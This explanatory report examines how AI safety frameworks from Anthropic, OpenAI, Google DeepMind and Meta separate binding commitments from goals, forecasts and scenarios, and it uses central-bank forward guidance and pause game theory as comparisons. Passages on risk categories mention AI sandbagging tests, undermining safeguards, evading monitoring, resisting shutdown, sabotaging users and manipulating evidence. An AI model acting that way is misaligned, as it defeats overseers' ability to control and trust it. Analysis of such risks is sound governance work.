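# Near-term commitments and long-range scenarios in AI safety frameworks, national AI strategies and compute plans

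## What separates a promise from a goal, a forecast and a scenario

AI companies and governments publish documents about how they will handle more capable AI systems. In a single document, a company may promise to test its next model before release, say that it hopes to solve a harder safety problem within a few years, and describe a world a decade away in which machines do most scientific research. Only the first is a promise, but readers in a hurry can mistake the others for promises, which causes trouble years later when someone checks whether the company kept its word.

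Most such statements appear in three kinds of document. A company safety framework is a published policy on how a company will test for and limit severe risks from its most capable models, such as help with making biological weapons. Companies began publishing these frameworks in September 2023, and at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish them. Twelve companies had done so by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Nine of the twelve use capability thresholds, which are levels of model ability at which the company is supposed to strengthen its protections.

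A national AI strategy is a government's plan for what it will fund, build and regulate, while an official outlook is a government or intergovernmental report on how AI may develop. For example, the British Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) describes five possible versions of 2030 and opens with a notice that it is not a statement of policy.

A compute plan sets out how much computing capacity a company or government intends to build, usually in dollars, chips or gigawatts of power. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) mentions a well-known example, OpenAI's Stargate data-centre project, with pledges of $500 billion over four years.

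### The kinds of statement

A commitment is a statement that a named body will do a specific thing by a date, or from now on. In ordinary language it is a promise, which differs from a mere report of one's plans because it creates a duty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Promises* (2008) explains that people take on this duty voluntarily and owe it only to those they promised. It quotes the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, who held that the person who receives a promise gains temporary authority over what the promiser does in that matter. Published corporate promises fit this account awkwardly, because a company that posts a safety framework on its website usually does not say to whom it owes this duty. It is therefore unclear who could complain of a breach or release the company from its promise.

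A goal is a result that a body says it aims for without binding itself to reach it. A body that misses a goal has fallen short, but one that breaks a promise has also wronged whoever relied on it.

A forecast states what its author expects to happen, with or without a probability. It can turn out to be wrong, but it can't be broken the way a promise can. Bengio and colleagues report a pilot study in which forecasters estimated how likely it was that AI would soon progress as much in two years as it did in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The median estimate was 20% among AI forecasting experts and 8% among skilled generalist forecasters.

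A long-range scenario describes a possible future for use in planning, without claiming that it will happen. The Government Office for Science calls its scenarios tools, not predictions, and does not assess their likelihood. It also leaves out any action by the British government, so that officials can test different policies against each scenario. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026), written for the OECD, presents four scenarios that range from stalled progress to AI systems that match human remote workers. Bengio and colleagues, who reprint them, describe all four as plausible. Almost whatever happens, a range that wide will include something like the real 2030. Planners want that coverage, but it also means that nobody can score the set for accuracy.

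Forecasts and scenarios often appear in the same publication. The first key finding in *AI Scenarios 2030*, for example, is a forecast that AI capabilities will continue to increase. It could turn out false, unlike the scenarios that are the publication's main content.

Two more kinds of statement are specific to safety policy. An if-then commitment is a promise to act when a stated condition is met, usually when a model reaches a given capability. The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) gives the standard form: if a model has capability X, protections Y must be in place, and the developer will delay the model if it needs more time to build them. In the paper's main example, the condition (the "tripwire") is that a model can coach a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of making and releasing a weapon of mass destruction. The developer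 may then deploy the model only where a determined user would reliably fail to get that advice, and must store its weights (the numbers that make up the trained system) where a terrorist group would be very unlikely to steal them.

People can accept such a rule without agreeing on when the danger will arrive, which is part of its appeal. It gives protections soon to those who expect the danger soon, and requires little more than testing from those who expect it late or never.

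An industry-wide recommendation is a measure that a company says all developers should take but that it does not promise to take alone. It can sound as strict as a commitment because it may describe the same measure in the same detail, but it does not bind the company or any other developer.

### How far off, and how firm

How firm a statement is doesn't depend on how far away its date is. A government that sells a thirty-year bond makes a firm promise about a distant date, while a company that writes "we may share a summary with researchers next month" promises almost nothing. An if-then commitment can be fully firm even though its condition may be met next month, in ten years or never.

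The verb in a statement is a rough guide to how firm the statement is. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) compares successive versions of company safety frameworks and ranks their wording by strength. The strongest group is "must", "will" and "commit to", along with the plain present tense ("we test every model before release"), because in a policy document the present tense describes a standing practice. Next come "intend", "aim" and "expect", then "may", "could" and "consider", and finally "recommend" and "encourage". Zhu counts everything from "must" down to "may" as a commitment of some strength. A narrower usage works better for judging who kept their word, with only the strongest group counted as commitments and "we aim to" treated as stating a goal.

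A verb at the top of the ladder can still commit a company to very little, as in "We will take appropriate measures." Zhu therefore also tracks what a commitment covers, what triggers it, who must act, what the company must disclose and what follows from a given result. Tracking only the verbs would miss most of the substantive edits in Zhu's collection, which change scope, actor or consequence.

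### Guidance that predicts and guidance that binds

Economists ran into the same problem with central banks. From the end of 2008 the US Federal Reserve held its main interest rate near zero and could not usefully cut it further. It could still talk about future rates, which economists call forward guidance. At first its rate-setting committee said only that rates would probably stay very low "for some time". In August 2011 it named a date, mid-2013, and in January 2012 moved it to late 2014.

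Campbell, Evans and colleagues (2012), in *Macroeconomic Effects of Federal Reserve Forward Guidance*, pointed out that the Federal Reserve's "late 2014" guidance could be read in two ways. Its policy committee might have been promising to keep interest rates low until then even if the economy recovered sooner, or it might have been forecasting what it would ordinarily do if the economy stayed as weak as it expected. The paper calls the first kind of guidance Odyssean, because it publicly commits the bank, as Odysseus committed himself by being tied to the mast. It calls the second kind Delphic, because it only foretells, like an oracle. Although one of the four economists regularly attended the committee's meetings, the paper relies on public information, as any outsider would have to.

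If people believe a central bank's promise to keep rates low even after a recovery begins, they expect a boom and spend more today. Once the recovery comes, the bank has already had that benefit and has ordinary reasons to raise rates. Campbell and colleagues note that only its reputation holds it to the promise. A company that promises to hold back a dangerous model it has not yet built will face a similar temptation once the model is ready to sell.

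Even specialists read such statements in opposite ways. *Forward Guidance and Heterogeneous Beliefs* (Andrade, Gaballo and colleagues, 2018) studied professional forecasters in the United States while the Federal Reserve was naming dates. The forecasters agreed about interest rates one and two years ahead more closely than at any time since at least 1982, yet some raised their forecasts of inflation and consumption while others lowered them. The paper estimated how each forecaster had linked interest rates to the state of the economy before the crisis, then used that link to calculate the rate implied by each one's new outlook. The optimists expected rates below that figure, as if the Federal Reserve had promised extra help, while the pessimists expected rates at or above it, as if the Federal Reserve had merely predicted hard times. This interpretation is inferred from their forecasts, and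 nobody asked them how they had read the statement. It does match a 2014 complaint by Charles Plosser, quoted in the paper, that the committee had "not been clear about the purpose of its forward guidance".

Part of the confusion comes from grammar. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Speech Acts* gives the example "You'll be more punctual in the future", which might be a prediction, a command or a threat. Similarly, "we will finish the safeguards by March" can express a promise or an expectation. This ambiguity is greatest when speakers forecast their own conduct. A central bank sets its own interest rate, and a company largely decides how many data centres it will try to build. When either one names a figure and a date, listeners can reasonably hear a pledge, and the speaker can reasonably say afterwards that it was only an estimate. Nobody mistakes a civil servant's forecast of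 world AI progress for a promise, because the civil servant does not control that progress.

### What makes a statement gradable

A gradable statement can later be marked as met or unmet by an outsider. It has five parts: an actor, an action or outcome, a date or condition, a measure, and a method for deciding whether the actor met that measure. The last two are easy to confuse. The measure is a quantity or standard, such as a score on a named test. The method sets out who applies the measure, what evidence they use, and who settles disputes.

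Charles Evans, who co-wrote the 2012 paper, had proposed an if-then commitment with numerical thresholds, in which the Federal Reserve would pledge to begin raising rates if unemployment fell below 7% or expected medium-term inflation rose above 3%. Government statisticians publish the unemployment rate every month, so anyone could see when that condition was met and check what the Fed did next. AI capability thresholds have no comparable public measure. The developer usually chooses the test, runs it and decides how much of the result to release.

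Forecasts can be graded too, but on the author's judgment, whereas commitments are graded on conduct. A single outcome also shows less about a forecast than about a commitment. If an expert gives an event a 20% chance and it happens, the expert may still have been right about the odds, and it takes many such forecasts to judge how accurate the expert's odds are.

### An invented example

Suppose that a company called Larkmoor AI publishes a short policy in January 2027. Both the company and the policy are invented. The policy has four sentences:

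1. By 30 June 2027, Larkmoor will publish an outside firm's audit of the security of the servers that hold its model weights.
2. If a Larkmoor model enables people with no biology training to complete half the steps of our laboratory test, we will not release it until an outside team has spent 200 hours trying to defeat its safeguards and failed.
3. We aim to lead the industry in making AI safe and trustworthy.
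4. By 2035, AI systems may carry out most scientific research, and governments may license every large training run.

The audit sentence is a dated commitment, and checking it takes a few minutes. On 1 July 2027 an outsider can look for the audit, its date and the name of the firm that did it. If Larkmoor has posted nothing, it has broken its promise. People could still dispute whether a one-page summary counts as an audit. The wording also doesn't require the servers to pass, so Larkmoor could keep this promise even if its servers were badly protected.

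The laboratory sentence binds Larkmoor just as firmly, but it sets no date for checking compliance, though an outsider can check each time Larkmoor releases a model. The outsider would need the test procedure, the model's score, the date Larkmoor obtained it and, if the model crossed the threshold, a signed report from the outside team dated before the release. Without published scores, an outsider cannot tell whether no model has crossed the threshold or Larkmoor has not disclosed one that did. Even a low published score needs careful reading because, as the Carnegie Endowment paper warns, a model that seems to lack an ability may show it when prompted differently, trained further or given more tools. If no model ever reaches the threshold, Larkmoor will never have broken the promise, but nobody will know whether it would have kept it.

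The sentence about leading the industry cannot be checked, now or later, because it names only an actor and a direction. Larkmoor could fix this by, for instance, aiming for first place in a named independent ranking by the end of 2028. That would still be a goal rather than a promise, but readers could check whether Larkmoor had met it.

The 2035 sentence is a scenario. Because it says only "may", a mismatch with the world in 2035 would not count against Larkmoor. Outsiders could make a more useful check much sooner by looking at whether Larkmoor used the scenario, for example to write a plan for a world with licensed training runs. If Larkmoor had attached a probability to each half of the sentence and said how it would recognise "most scientific research", it would have made two forecasts that outsiders could score alongside its others.

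Companies and governments seldom sort the statements in their documents this way, which raises three questions. How do they separate what they promise now from what they leave as a goal, a condition, a recommendation or a scenario? Does doing so make them more honest about what they can deliver, or harder to hold to account? What would they have to disclose, and when, for an outsider to grade their statements years later?

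## How company safety frameworks divide present duties from future ones

A company that writes a safety framework has to decide how much to promise about models it can't yet build or test. Some companies put off writing the rules for those models. Others write them now but apply them only once a model reaches a capability threshold, or treat a danger as a research topic until they understand it better. Companies also recommend measures for the whole industry that they don't adopt alone, and make some promises depend on what their rivals do. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has used all of these approaches since 2023.

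### Rules left for later

Anthropic (2023) organised its first *Responsible Scaling Policy* around "AI safety levels", or ASLs, modelled loosely on the American biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. It placed its models at the time in ASL-2. A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse, or if it succeeded at half of a set of tasks testing whether it could copy itself and survive without human help. Anthropic wrote detailed rules for storing, testing and releasing models at both levels.

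In its policy, Anthropic offered only guesses about ASL-4 and warned that they were "likely to bear little resemblance to the final version". Instead of setting rules, it committed to defining the ASL-4 evaluations before it first trained an ASL-3 model, the ASL-5 evaluations before it trained an ASL-4 model, and so on. When it announced the policy, Anthropic added that ASL-4 might require methods of assurance that were still unsolved research problems.

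Outsiders can check a promise like this by whether the ASL-4 evaluations exist when Anthropic trains an ASL-3 model. But Anthropic withdrew the promise before then, in version 2.1, effective 31 March 2025, according to the changelog in version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). It explained that capability thresholds don't fall naturally into discrete levels, and committed instead to reconsider its whole list of thresholds each time it upgraded its safeguards. Less than two months later, it released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 protections.

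The new promise is weaker because a company can reconsider a list without publishing anything new. In the same revision, Anthropic did fill in some of the long-range part of its framework by adding a threshold for models that could substantially help the weapons programmes of moderately resourced states. The short summary on Anthropic's website mentioned the new commitment but not the one it replaced.

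### Duties that wait for a threshold

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) relies mainly on if-then commitments. It tracks three areas of capability (biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement) and sets two thresholds in each. A model reaches High when it significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, defined as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. It reaches Critical when it creates a meaningful risk of a new kind of threat. In biology, a High model gives people with basic training meaningfully more help in making a known weapon than the tools available in 2021 did. A Critical model enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new agent, or does all the engineering itself once connected to the right equipment.

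OpenAI promises not to deploy a High model until its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. For a Critical model, OpenAI's duties begin during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. In all three areas, the company's rule is to halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard.

The April 2025 text firmly requires a halt but doesn't contain the standard that would end it. OpenAI had yet to write that standard, so the length of a halt would depend on how quickly the company did so. OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model triggered a halt. In August 2026, when it announced plans to "evolve" the framework, it already had early evidence that a coming model called Astra might be Critical in cybersecurity, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). OpenAI's *Path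 to Astra* classed the model as Critical two weeks later.

Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels. In the third version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, published in September 2025, it sets each level by identifying a way a model could cause severe harm and the minimum abilities the model would need to do so. Before releasing a model that has reached one of these levels, the company reviews a safety case, a written argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. The third version extended this review to large internal deployments of models that could greatly speed up AI research.

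Meta's first *Frontier AI Framework*, of February 2025, starts from attack scenarios. If a model would uniquely enable someone to carry out one of them, and Meta can't reduce the risk, Meta stops development. If the model would only give significant help, Meta withholds release until its safeguards reduce the risk to a moderate level. On a plain reading, "uniquely" means that a model that merely matched a dangerous tool already available elsewhere would not reach the threshold for stopping development.

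### Dangers treated as research topics

OpenAI puts a danger on its tracked list only if it is plausible, measurable and severe, could not be brought about with the tools of 2021, and would cause harms that are immediate or impossible to remedy. It lists other dangers that might still prove severe as Research Categories. In April 2025 these were acting alone over long periods, deliberately underperforming on tests, undermining safeguards, nuclear and radiological weapons, and autonomous replication, meaning a model's ability to copy itself, gather resources and resist shutdown.

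For topics not yet on its tracked list, OpenAI promises to study how the harm might come about, work on ways to measure it, and share summaries "where feasible". It also lists a potential response to each. For autonomous replication, that response is to move the topic to the tracked list, so evidence of the danger would lead first to a change in the framework and only then to duties about models.

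How far off a danger seems only partly explains this sorting. OpenAI moved nuclear capabilities to the research list partly because nobody can fully study weapons development without classified information, a limit that applies however soon the danger might arrive. Some research topics also carry duties already. For example, once a model reaches High or Critical in a tracked area, OpenAI requires a report on its safeguards against the model itself acting harmfully.

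Google DeepMind describes its approach to models that might undermine human control as exploratory. It proposes automated monitoring for models that can reason well enough to get round basic oversight. It offers a programme of research for models that could get round the monitoring too.

### What Anthropic removed and added in 2026

Until February 2026, Anthropic's levels and thresholds all depended on a promise to stop if its models became too capable for its safeguards. Under the steps it set out in 2023, the company would pause training and analyse the danger if a model's test results crossed a warning line before the security for the next level was ready. If the model really was close to the next level, training would not resume until Anthropic had defined that level and put its security measures in place. If the model had already passed it, Anthropic would immediately lock down access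 to the weights, and executives would decide whether to delete them. The company also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement for the British government, called the promise to pause perhaps the most notable aspect of the company's *Responsible Scaling Policy*. Version 2.2 (2025) still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep the risks below acceptable levels.

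Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), effective 24 February, removed that unilateral promise. Anthropic said the world might be less safe if one developer paused while others went ahead with weaker protections. The company now separates its own plans, which it expects to achieve whatever other companies do, from more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry, which it declines to follow alone.

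It also stopped listing the specific controls that future models would need. Earlier versions had tried to, but Anthropic concluded that such lists were too rigid. Under the recommendations, a developer should make "a strong argument" that its models are safe, without any set method for doing so. Anthropic acknowledged a drawback of this flexibility, that companies may differ greatly on what counts as a good argument.

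Version 3.0 added two kinds of publication. The Frontier Safety Roadmap lists safety goals on which Anthropic publicly grades itself, though it calls them "not hard commitments". Anthropic makes a firmer commitment to Risk Reports, which assess its models and protections, promising to publish one every three to six months. It also promises an outside review whenever a report covers a "highly capable" model and omits information that a safety researcher would need to judge the risk. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, welcomes both documents for their transparency but notes that they still rely largely on self-reporting.

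### One row of Anthropic's table

Version 3 centres on a table that lists capability thresholds, Anthropic's plan for each, and its recommendation to the industry. Two rows cover chemical and biological weapons, and a third covers misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, meaning AI that might sabotage the people who rely on it. The last row, on automated research, contains the most distant and demanding case.

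Anthropic's current wording concerns AI that could do, or dramatically speed up, the work of large teams of top researchers in fields such as energy, robotics, weapons and AI itself. For now, the company assesses only AI research. It will consider the threshold met if its models could replace all its research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, which it takes to mean within a factor of five, or if AI progress accelerates dramatically for reasons that probably relate to automation.

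The definition of "dramatically" requires that Anthropic observe or expect overall AI capabilities to advance at double both the rate it would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models. It must also be plausible that automation accounts for much of the doubling, in such a way that progress seems likely to speed up further.

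A footnote gives an example of "double the rate of progress". Suppose that in a normal year developers triple both the computing power they use for training and the efficiency of their methods, so effective scale grows ninefold (3 × 3). Doubling the rate means making two years of such progress in one. Since the second year's gains multiply the first's, effective scale would grow 81-fold (9 × 9) rather than 18-fold.

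That makes the threshold higher than it may sound. If AI doubled the pace at which methods improve but computing power still tripled, the year's gain would be 3 × 9 = 27. The normal yearly gain is 9, and 27 = 9^1.5, so progress would be one and a half times as fast as normal, short of the threshold. Anthropic warns in the same footnote that doubling researchers' productivity doesn't necessarily double the rate of progress.

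OpenAI set its Critical threshold for self-improvement higher still. Either a superhuman research agent or a sustained acceleration in progress would meet it. The acceleration would have to deliver a full generation of improvement, such as the step from OpenAI's o1 model to o3, in a fifth of the time equivalent progress took in 2024, and last for several months. At the ninefold annual rate in Anthropic's illustrative figures, five years of progress in one would be about a 59,000-fold increase. The two companies measure from different baselines, so this comparison is rough.

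Anthropic's phrase "observe or expect" also lets it declare the threshold met before any model has caused the acceleration. It did so in a November 2026 securities filing, which *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes.

The middle column lists what Anthropic will do about AI this advanced. It will complete "moonshot" research projects on defence against the world's best-resourced attackers. It will keep central logs of all critical AI development and use AI to search them for threats, which it calls "eyes on everything". It will assess Claude's alignment systematically and develop internal red-teaming (attempts to break its own safeguards) that outperforms the combined efforts of the outsiders in its bug bounty programmes. It will report on all this in Risk Reports that at least one independent expert reviews.

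The verb throughout is "will", the strongest kind. According to another footnote, however, the column only summarises plans Anthropic set out elsewhere, and some of them come from the Roadmap, whose goals are not binding. One of these is the red-teaming item, which someone reading only the table would take for a promise. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* lists it as a goal for 1 January 2027 that the company had "moderate confidence" of reaching. The company completed it early, in October 2026.

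The standards in the right-hand column are much more demanding. A developer should make a strong argument that no user, even one backed by a leading state, will become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using the model or stealing it. Anthropic thinks this would probably require about the fourth of the five security levels defined by the think tank RAND. The developer should make the same case about malicious insiders, including its chief executive. It should also argue that the models themselves are unlikely to cause catastrophic harm, and that argument should account for the possibility that AI systems have manipulated some of the evidence.

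Anthropic's own plan mostly describes work it will do, while its recommendation describes results that developers should achieve. For example, it promises research into extraordinary security but recommends that developers have security good enough to make theft by a well-resourced attacker unlikely. The gap is smaller for nearer-term risks such as known chemical and biological weapons, where Anthropic expects to meet its recommendation continuously but does not guarantee it. For automated research, it expects only to "lead the industry" in reducing risk, which it could do while falling far short of the recommendation.

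### Promises that depend on rivals

In 2023 Anthropic ruled out using the dangers of other companies' models to justify weaker protections for its own, to avoid a "race to the bottom". It made an exception for an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, in which it might loosen its restrictions after consulting governments. That exception was much narrower than *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post by someone at Anthropic, suggests. The post maintains that the company's policy always had language about dropping key commitments if other developers didn't adopt similar ones.

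Version 3 contains three commitments that depend on competitors. The first applies if Anthropic has or is about to have a model that crosses the automated research threshold, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. Anthropic will then delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. The second applies if Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument. It will then match or exceed their protections, and delay development and deployment until it does. The third applies if a competitor adopts a better protection that Anthropic could copy at similar cost. Anthropic will then make a significant effort to catch up, but will not necessarily delay.

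Neither promise to delay applies when Anthropic is in a close race with even one careless rival, which is the situation it gave as its reason for dropping the unilateral pause. Anthropic says it would still strongly consider pausing in such a race. It also admits that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in, and outsiders will usually have less. If it goes ahead mainly because rivals pose similar risks, it must describe that comparison in its Risk Report and explain what it has done to alert the public and encourage regulation.

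Under OpenAI's clause, by contrast, a rival's conduct can loosen a duty that OpenAI already has. If another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements in that area. It must first rigorously confirm the release and judge that the change won't meaningfully increase overall risk, and it must announce the change and stay more protective than the rival. Fortune (2025) reported this as a willingness to consider releasing a "critical risk" model once a rival had released a similar one. That could happen, but the clause only allows OpenAI to adjust its safeguards. Releasing a model with none would break the requirement to stay more protective than the rival.

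Google DeepMind combined both ideas a year before Anthropic's rewrite. The February 2025 version of its framework described its protections as recommendations for the industry as a whole, and warned that Google DeepMind's own adoption might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones.

### Four more revisions in 2026

Anthropic revised version 3 four times in less than five months. It had the most trouble with the automated research threshold. In the February wording, a model crossed this threshold if it could compress two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into one. Readers pointed out that this could mean progress in AI capabilities or in researchers' productivity. Version 3.1, effective 2 April, settled on capabilities. It also stated more clearly that Anthropic could pause even when the policy didn't require it. Anthropic called both edits minor on its website, but conceded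 in the changelog that the first involved "some substantive changes".

Version 3.4, effective 8 July, addresses a harder case, in which the pace of progress would have halved without AI tools but holds steady with them. AI has then doubled the rate of progress relative to what it would have been. Anthropic decided that this would not meet the threshold, because the trend might continue unchanged and the threshold is meant to identify the start of runaway acceleration.

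The revisions in between dealt with oversight and weapons. Version 3.2, of 29 April, allowed the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose Anthropic's board and has no financial stake in the company, to request an outside review of a Risk Report. The trust must also approve the reviewers. Version 3.3, of 26 May, rewrote the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. The threshold had covered AI that significantly helped skilled teams cause damage far beyond that of COVID-19. It now covers AI that can substitute for the few hundred or so specialists whose scarcity holds such teams back, and the damage need only be comparable to that of COVID-19. The change is hard to call simply a tightening or a loosening, because it makes the required ability more specific but lowers the required level of harm.

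Version 3.4 also requires Anthropic to tell the public when it has redacted part of a Risk Report. Anthropic must now show the complete report to at least 200 employees, where it previously had to show it to all staff with regular clearance. Version 3.4 was still current when Anthropic last updated its policy page, on 2 December 2026.

### Who decides, and what binds

All four companies decide for themselves whether a model has crossed a threshold. At OpenAI, automated tests can suggest that it has, but the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of the company's leaders, also weighs other evidence and may order a deeper study. It then makes a recommendation, which OpenAI's leadership can reject. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust normally hear of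 the decision afterwards, but must approve it when the argument relies heavily on comparison with rivals. Anthropic's board must also approve any change to the policy, after consulting the trust.

The table compares the versions discussed above. "Binding from the start" covers duties that apply whether or not a new capability appears or a rival acts.

| | Anthropic, July 2026 | OpenAI, April 2025 | Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Meta, February 2025 |
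|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Binding from the start** | Publish a Risk Report every three to six months; maintain at least ASL-3 protections | Test covered models before deployment; publish results for major deployments | Test models for early warning of critical capability levels | Assess frontier models for cyber, chemical and biological risks |
| **Conditional** | Outside review of heavily redacted reports on highly capable models; delay in two situations that depend on rivals | Safeguards before deployment at High and during development at Critical; possible loosening if a rival releases an unsafe model | Review of a safety case before release once a model reaches a critical capability level | No release at High until risk falls; stop development at Critical |
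| **Goal, recommendation or research** | Roadmap goals; industry-wide recommendations | Research Categories | Exploratory approach to loss of human control; security levels recommended to the field | Better methods of evaluation |
| **Who decides** | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer; in some cases the board and trust | OpenAI leadership, on the advice of the Safety Advisory Group; a board committee oversees | Internal governance bodies | Senior company leaders |

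## The case for promising only what is near and controllable

Holden Karnofsky, who led Anthropic's 2026 rewrite of its Responsible Scaling Policy, has given the fullest defence of it. He had helped METR develop the idea of such policies in 2023, and he began pushing for the change in February 2025, a month after joining Anthropic full-time. In his personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he argues that a company should promise only what it is confident will still be a good idea later, and should publish the rest as goals or recommendations. He calls himself "affirmatively excited" about the new policy and does not present it as a retreat. But he concedes that readers could easily think Anthropic had bound itself to pause, and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression.

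He writes that a voluntary pause was never a core goal of these policies. He wanted them to make companies build protections urgently, give regulators tested practices to copy, and spread agreement about the risks. He thinks promises can do all that without being ironclad, because companies work hard to avoid the embarrassment of missing their own standards.

### When one developer pauses

The introduction to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) describes a collective action problem. Total risk depends on what every leading developer does, so if a careful one stops, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research. *Who Can Say No?* (2026), written outside the company, similarly argues that a developer that stops while its rivals continue may lose years of progress and drop out of the leading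 group without making anyone safer.

The claim that pausing alone is bad for the company is different from the claim that it is bad for the world, as an example can show. Suppose an invented company, Larkmoor, and a careless rival are both building dangerous models. While both race, Larkmoor's work has a 10% chance of causing a global catastrophe and the rival's has a 25% chance, independently of each other. The chance that neither causes one is 0.90 × 0.75 = 67.5%, so the total risk is 32.5%. Larkmoor values survival at 100 and its market share at another 60, and it would lose that share by pausing. Racing is worth 0.675 × 160 = 108 to Larkmoor.

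If Larkmoor pauses and its rival carries on as before, total risk falls to 25%. But the rival might become more dangerous, perhaps because it can no longer copy Larkmoor's safety research. If the rival's risk rises above 32.5%, the pause makes the world less safe.

| Larkmoor's own risk | Rival's risk after the pause | Total risk if both race | Total risk if Larkmoor pauses | Larkmoor's payoff from racing | Larkmoor's payoff from pausing |
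|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 25% (unchanged) | 32.5% | 25% | 108 | 75 |
| 10% | 35% | 32.5% | 35% | 108 | 65 |
| 30% | 35% | 47.5% | 35% | 84 | 65 |

In the last row, Larkmoor's own models are dangerous, and pausing helps the world even though the rival gets worse. Anthropic's old promise was meant for this situation, in which a company's safeguards are no longer adequate for its models. The collective-action argument works best for a company whose models are already fairly safe, and such a company has the least reason to pause. Karnofsky could fairly reply that a company often won't know which row describes its situation.

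Larkmoor also does better by racing in every row, so self-interest would lead it to race whether or not a pause helped the world. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, gives a similar example with two countries and illustrative numbers. The chance of catastrophe is 40% if both advance and 20% if only one does. A country that pauses alone halves the risk, but its payoff falls from 1.0 to 0.6 because its rival gains strategic control. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) models three competing labs that get through the most dangerous period in 18 months, compared with 69 months under a common rule. In the model, impatience and disregard for the danger to others can't explain that speed unless the labs are also competing for a commercial prize. When a company says it can't safely pause alone, outsiders therefore need to know both what it would lose and how it expects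 its rivals to respond.

Theorists disagree about that response. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, study two profit-seeking firms that can watch each other and change speed at any moment, where a disaster would end both firms' profits. The firms race when the danger is low, but when it is high enough, restraint is an equilibrium and racing at full speed regardless is not. Restraint is harder to sustain if firms can hide their newest capabilities until release, which is an argument for disclosure. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) is more pessimistic. It finds that because a catastrophe would hit winner and loser alike, the risk of one does not affect their decisions, which depend only on the fear of being beaten.

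Karnofsky is also pessimistic, but for a different reason. He thinks some companies close behind the leaders would see a rival's pause as an opportunity. He therefore rejects the comparison with a prisoner's dilemma, in which both sides would prefer a mutual halt, and does not see the race as a coordination problem. His view is hard to reconcile with the policy's own introduction. The mood among rivals has shifted since he wrote. Fudenberg and Koh report that in September 2026 Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk voiced support after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slowing frontier AI development. Voicing support is easy, but it makes the rivals' response harder to predict.

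The timing and form of a slowdown matter too. Gan simulates a leading country six months ahead of a follower that gets most of its early progress by absorbing the leader's advances. When the leader stops, the follower has less to absorb and needs 12 months to catch up. If the leader alone pauses for 12 months while continuing safety research, the chance of a global catastrophe falls from 80% to 29%, close to the 27% from a joint pause. But if the leader caps its monthly risk, which slows it mainly near the end, the chance rises to 97%, because the follower catches up when both countries' systems are most dangerous. These results assume that the danger ends for everyone once one country finishes. They support Anthropic's promise to delay when it has a clear lead, and they are evidence against the general claim that pausing alone is useless.

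### Measures a company could take alone

The collective-action argument explains why Anthropic dropped its promise to halt and why it won't promise security against the best-resourced states, which Karnofsky thinks would slow the company about as much as a pause. But the argument doesn't explain every measure that Anthropic moved to the industry-wide column.

If a model could do the work of an entry-level Anthropic researcher, the old policy required the company to write an "affirmative case" explaining how it had reduced the risks to acceptable levels. GovAI notes that Anthropic no longer commits to this, though the company recommends that developers make a "strong argument" for safety at the automated research threshold and may include some of the analysis in Risk Reports. A company that delays a model until the argument succeeds could lose its lead, but writing the argument and admitting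 where it fails would mostly take staff time. GovAI suggests other modest promises that Anthropic could have made whatever its rivals did, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals or board approval before it deploys models above a certain capability level.

Karnofsky's reasons for requiring outside review only at a very high threshold may be good, but they also have little to do with competitors. He says that no established organisation does this work, that an unreasonable reviewer could do lasting damage, and that many possible reviewers have social or financial ties to Anthropic's staff. He adds that the threshold should ideally be somewhat lower, and that it ended up where it did partly because the team ran short of time.

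### Rules written years ahead

Several of Anthropic's early rules did not hold up. In 2023 the company treated a model's modest ability to copy itself and survive without help as grounds for ASL-3 protections. By October 2024 it had decided that this level of ability did not call for those protections, according to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). It had also promised to test its models every three months, but changed the interval to six months after finding that the schedule led teams to favour frequent tests over thorough ones.

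The thresholds also became harder to apply as models approached them. In February 2026 Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 could not yet do an entry-level researcher's job, but said that ruling this out required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

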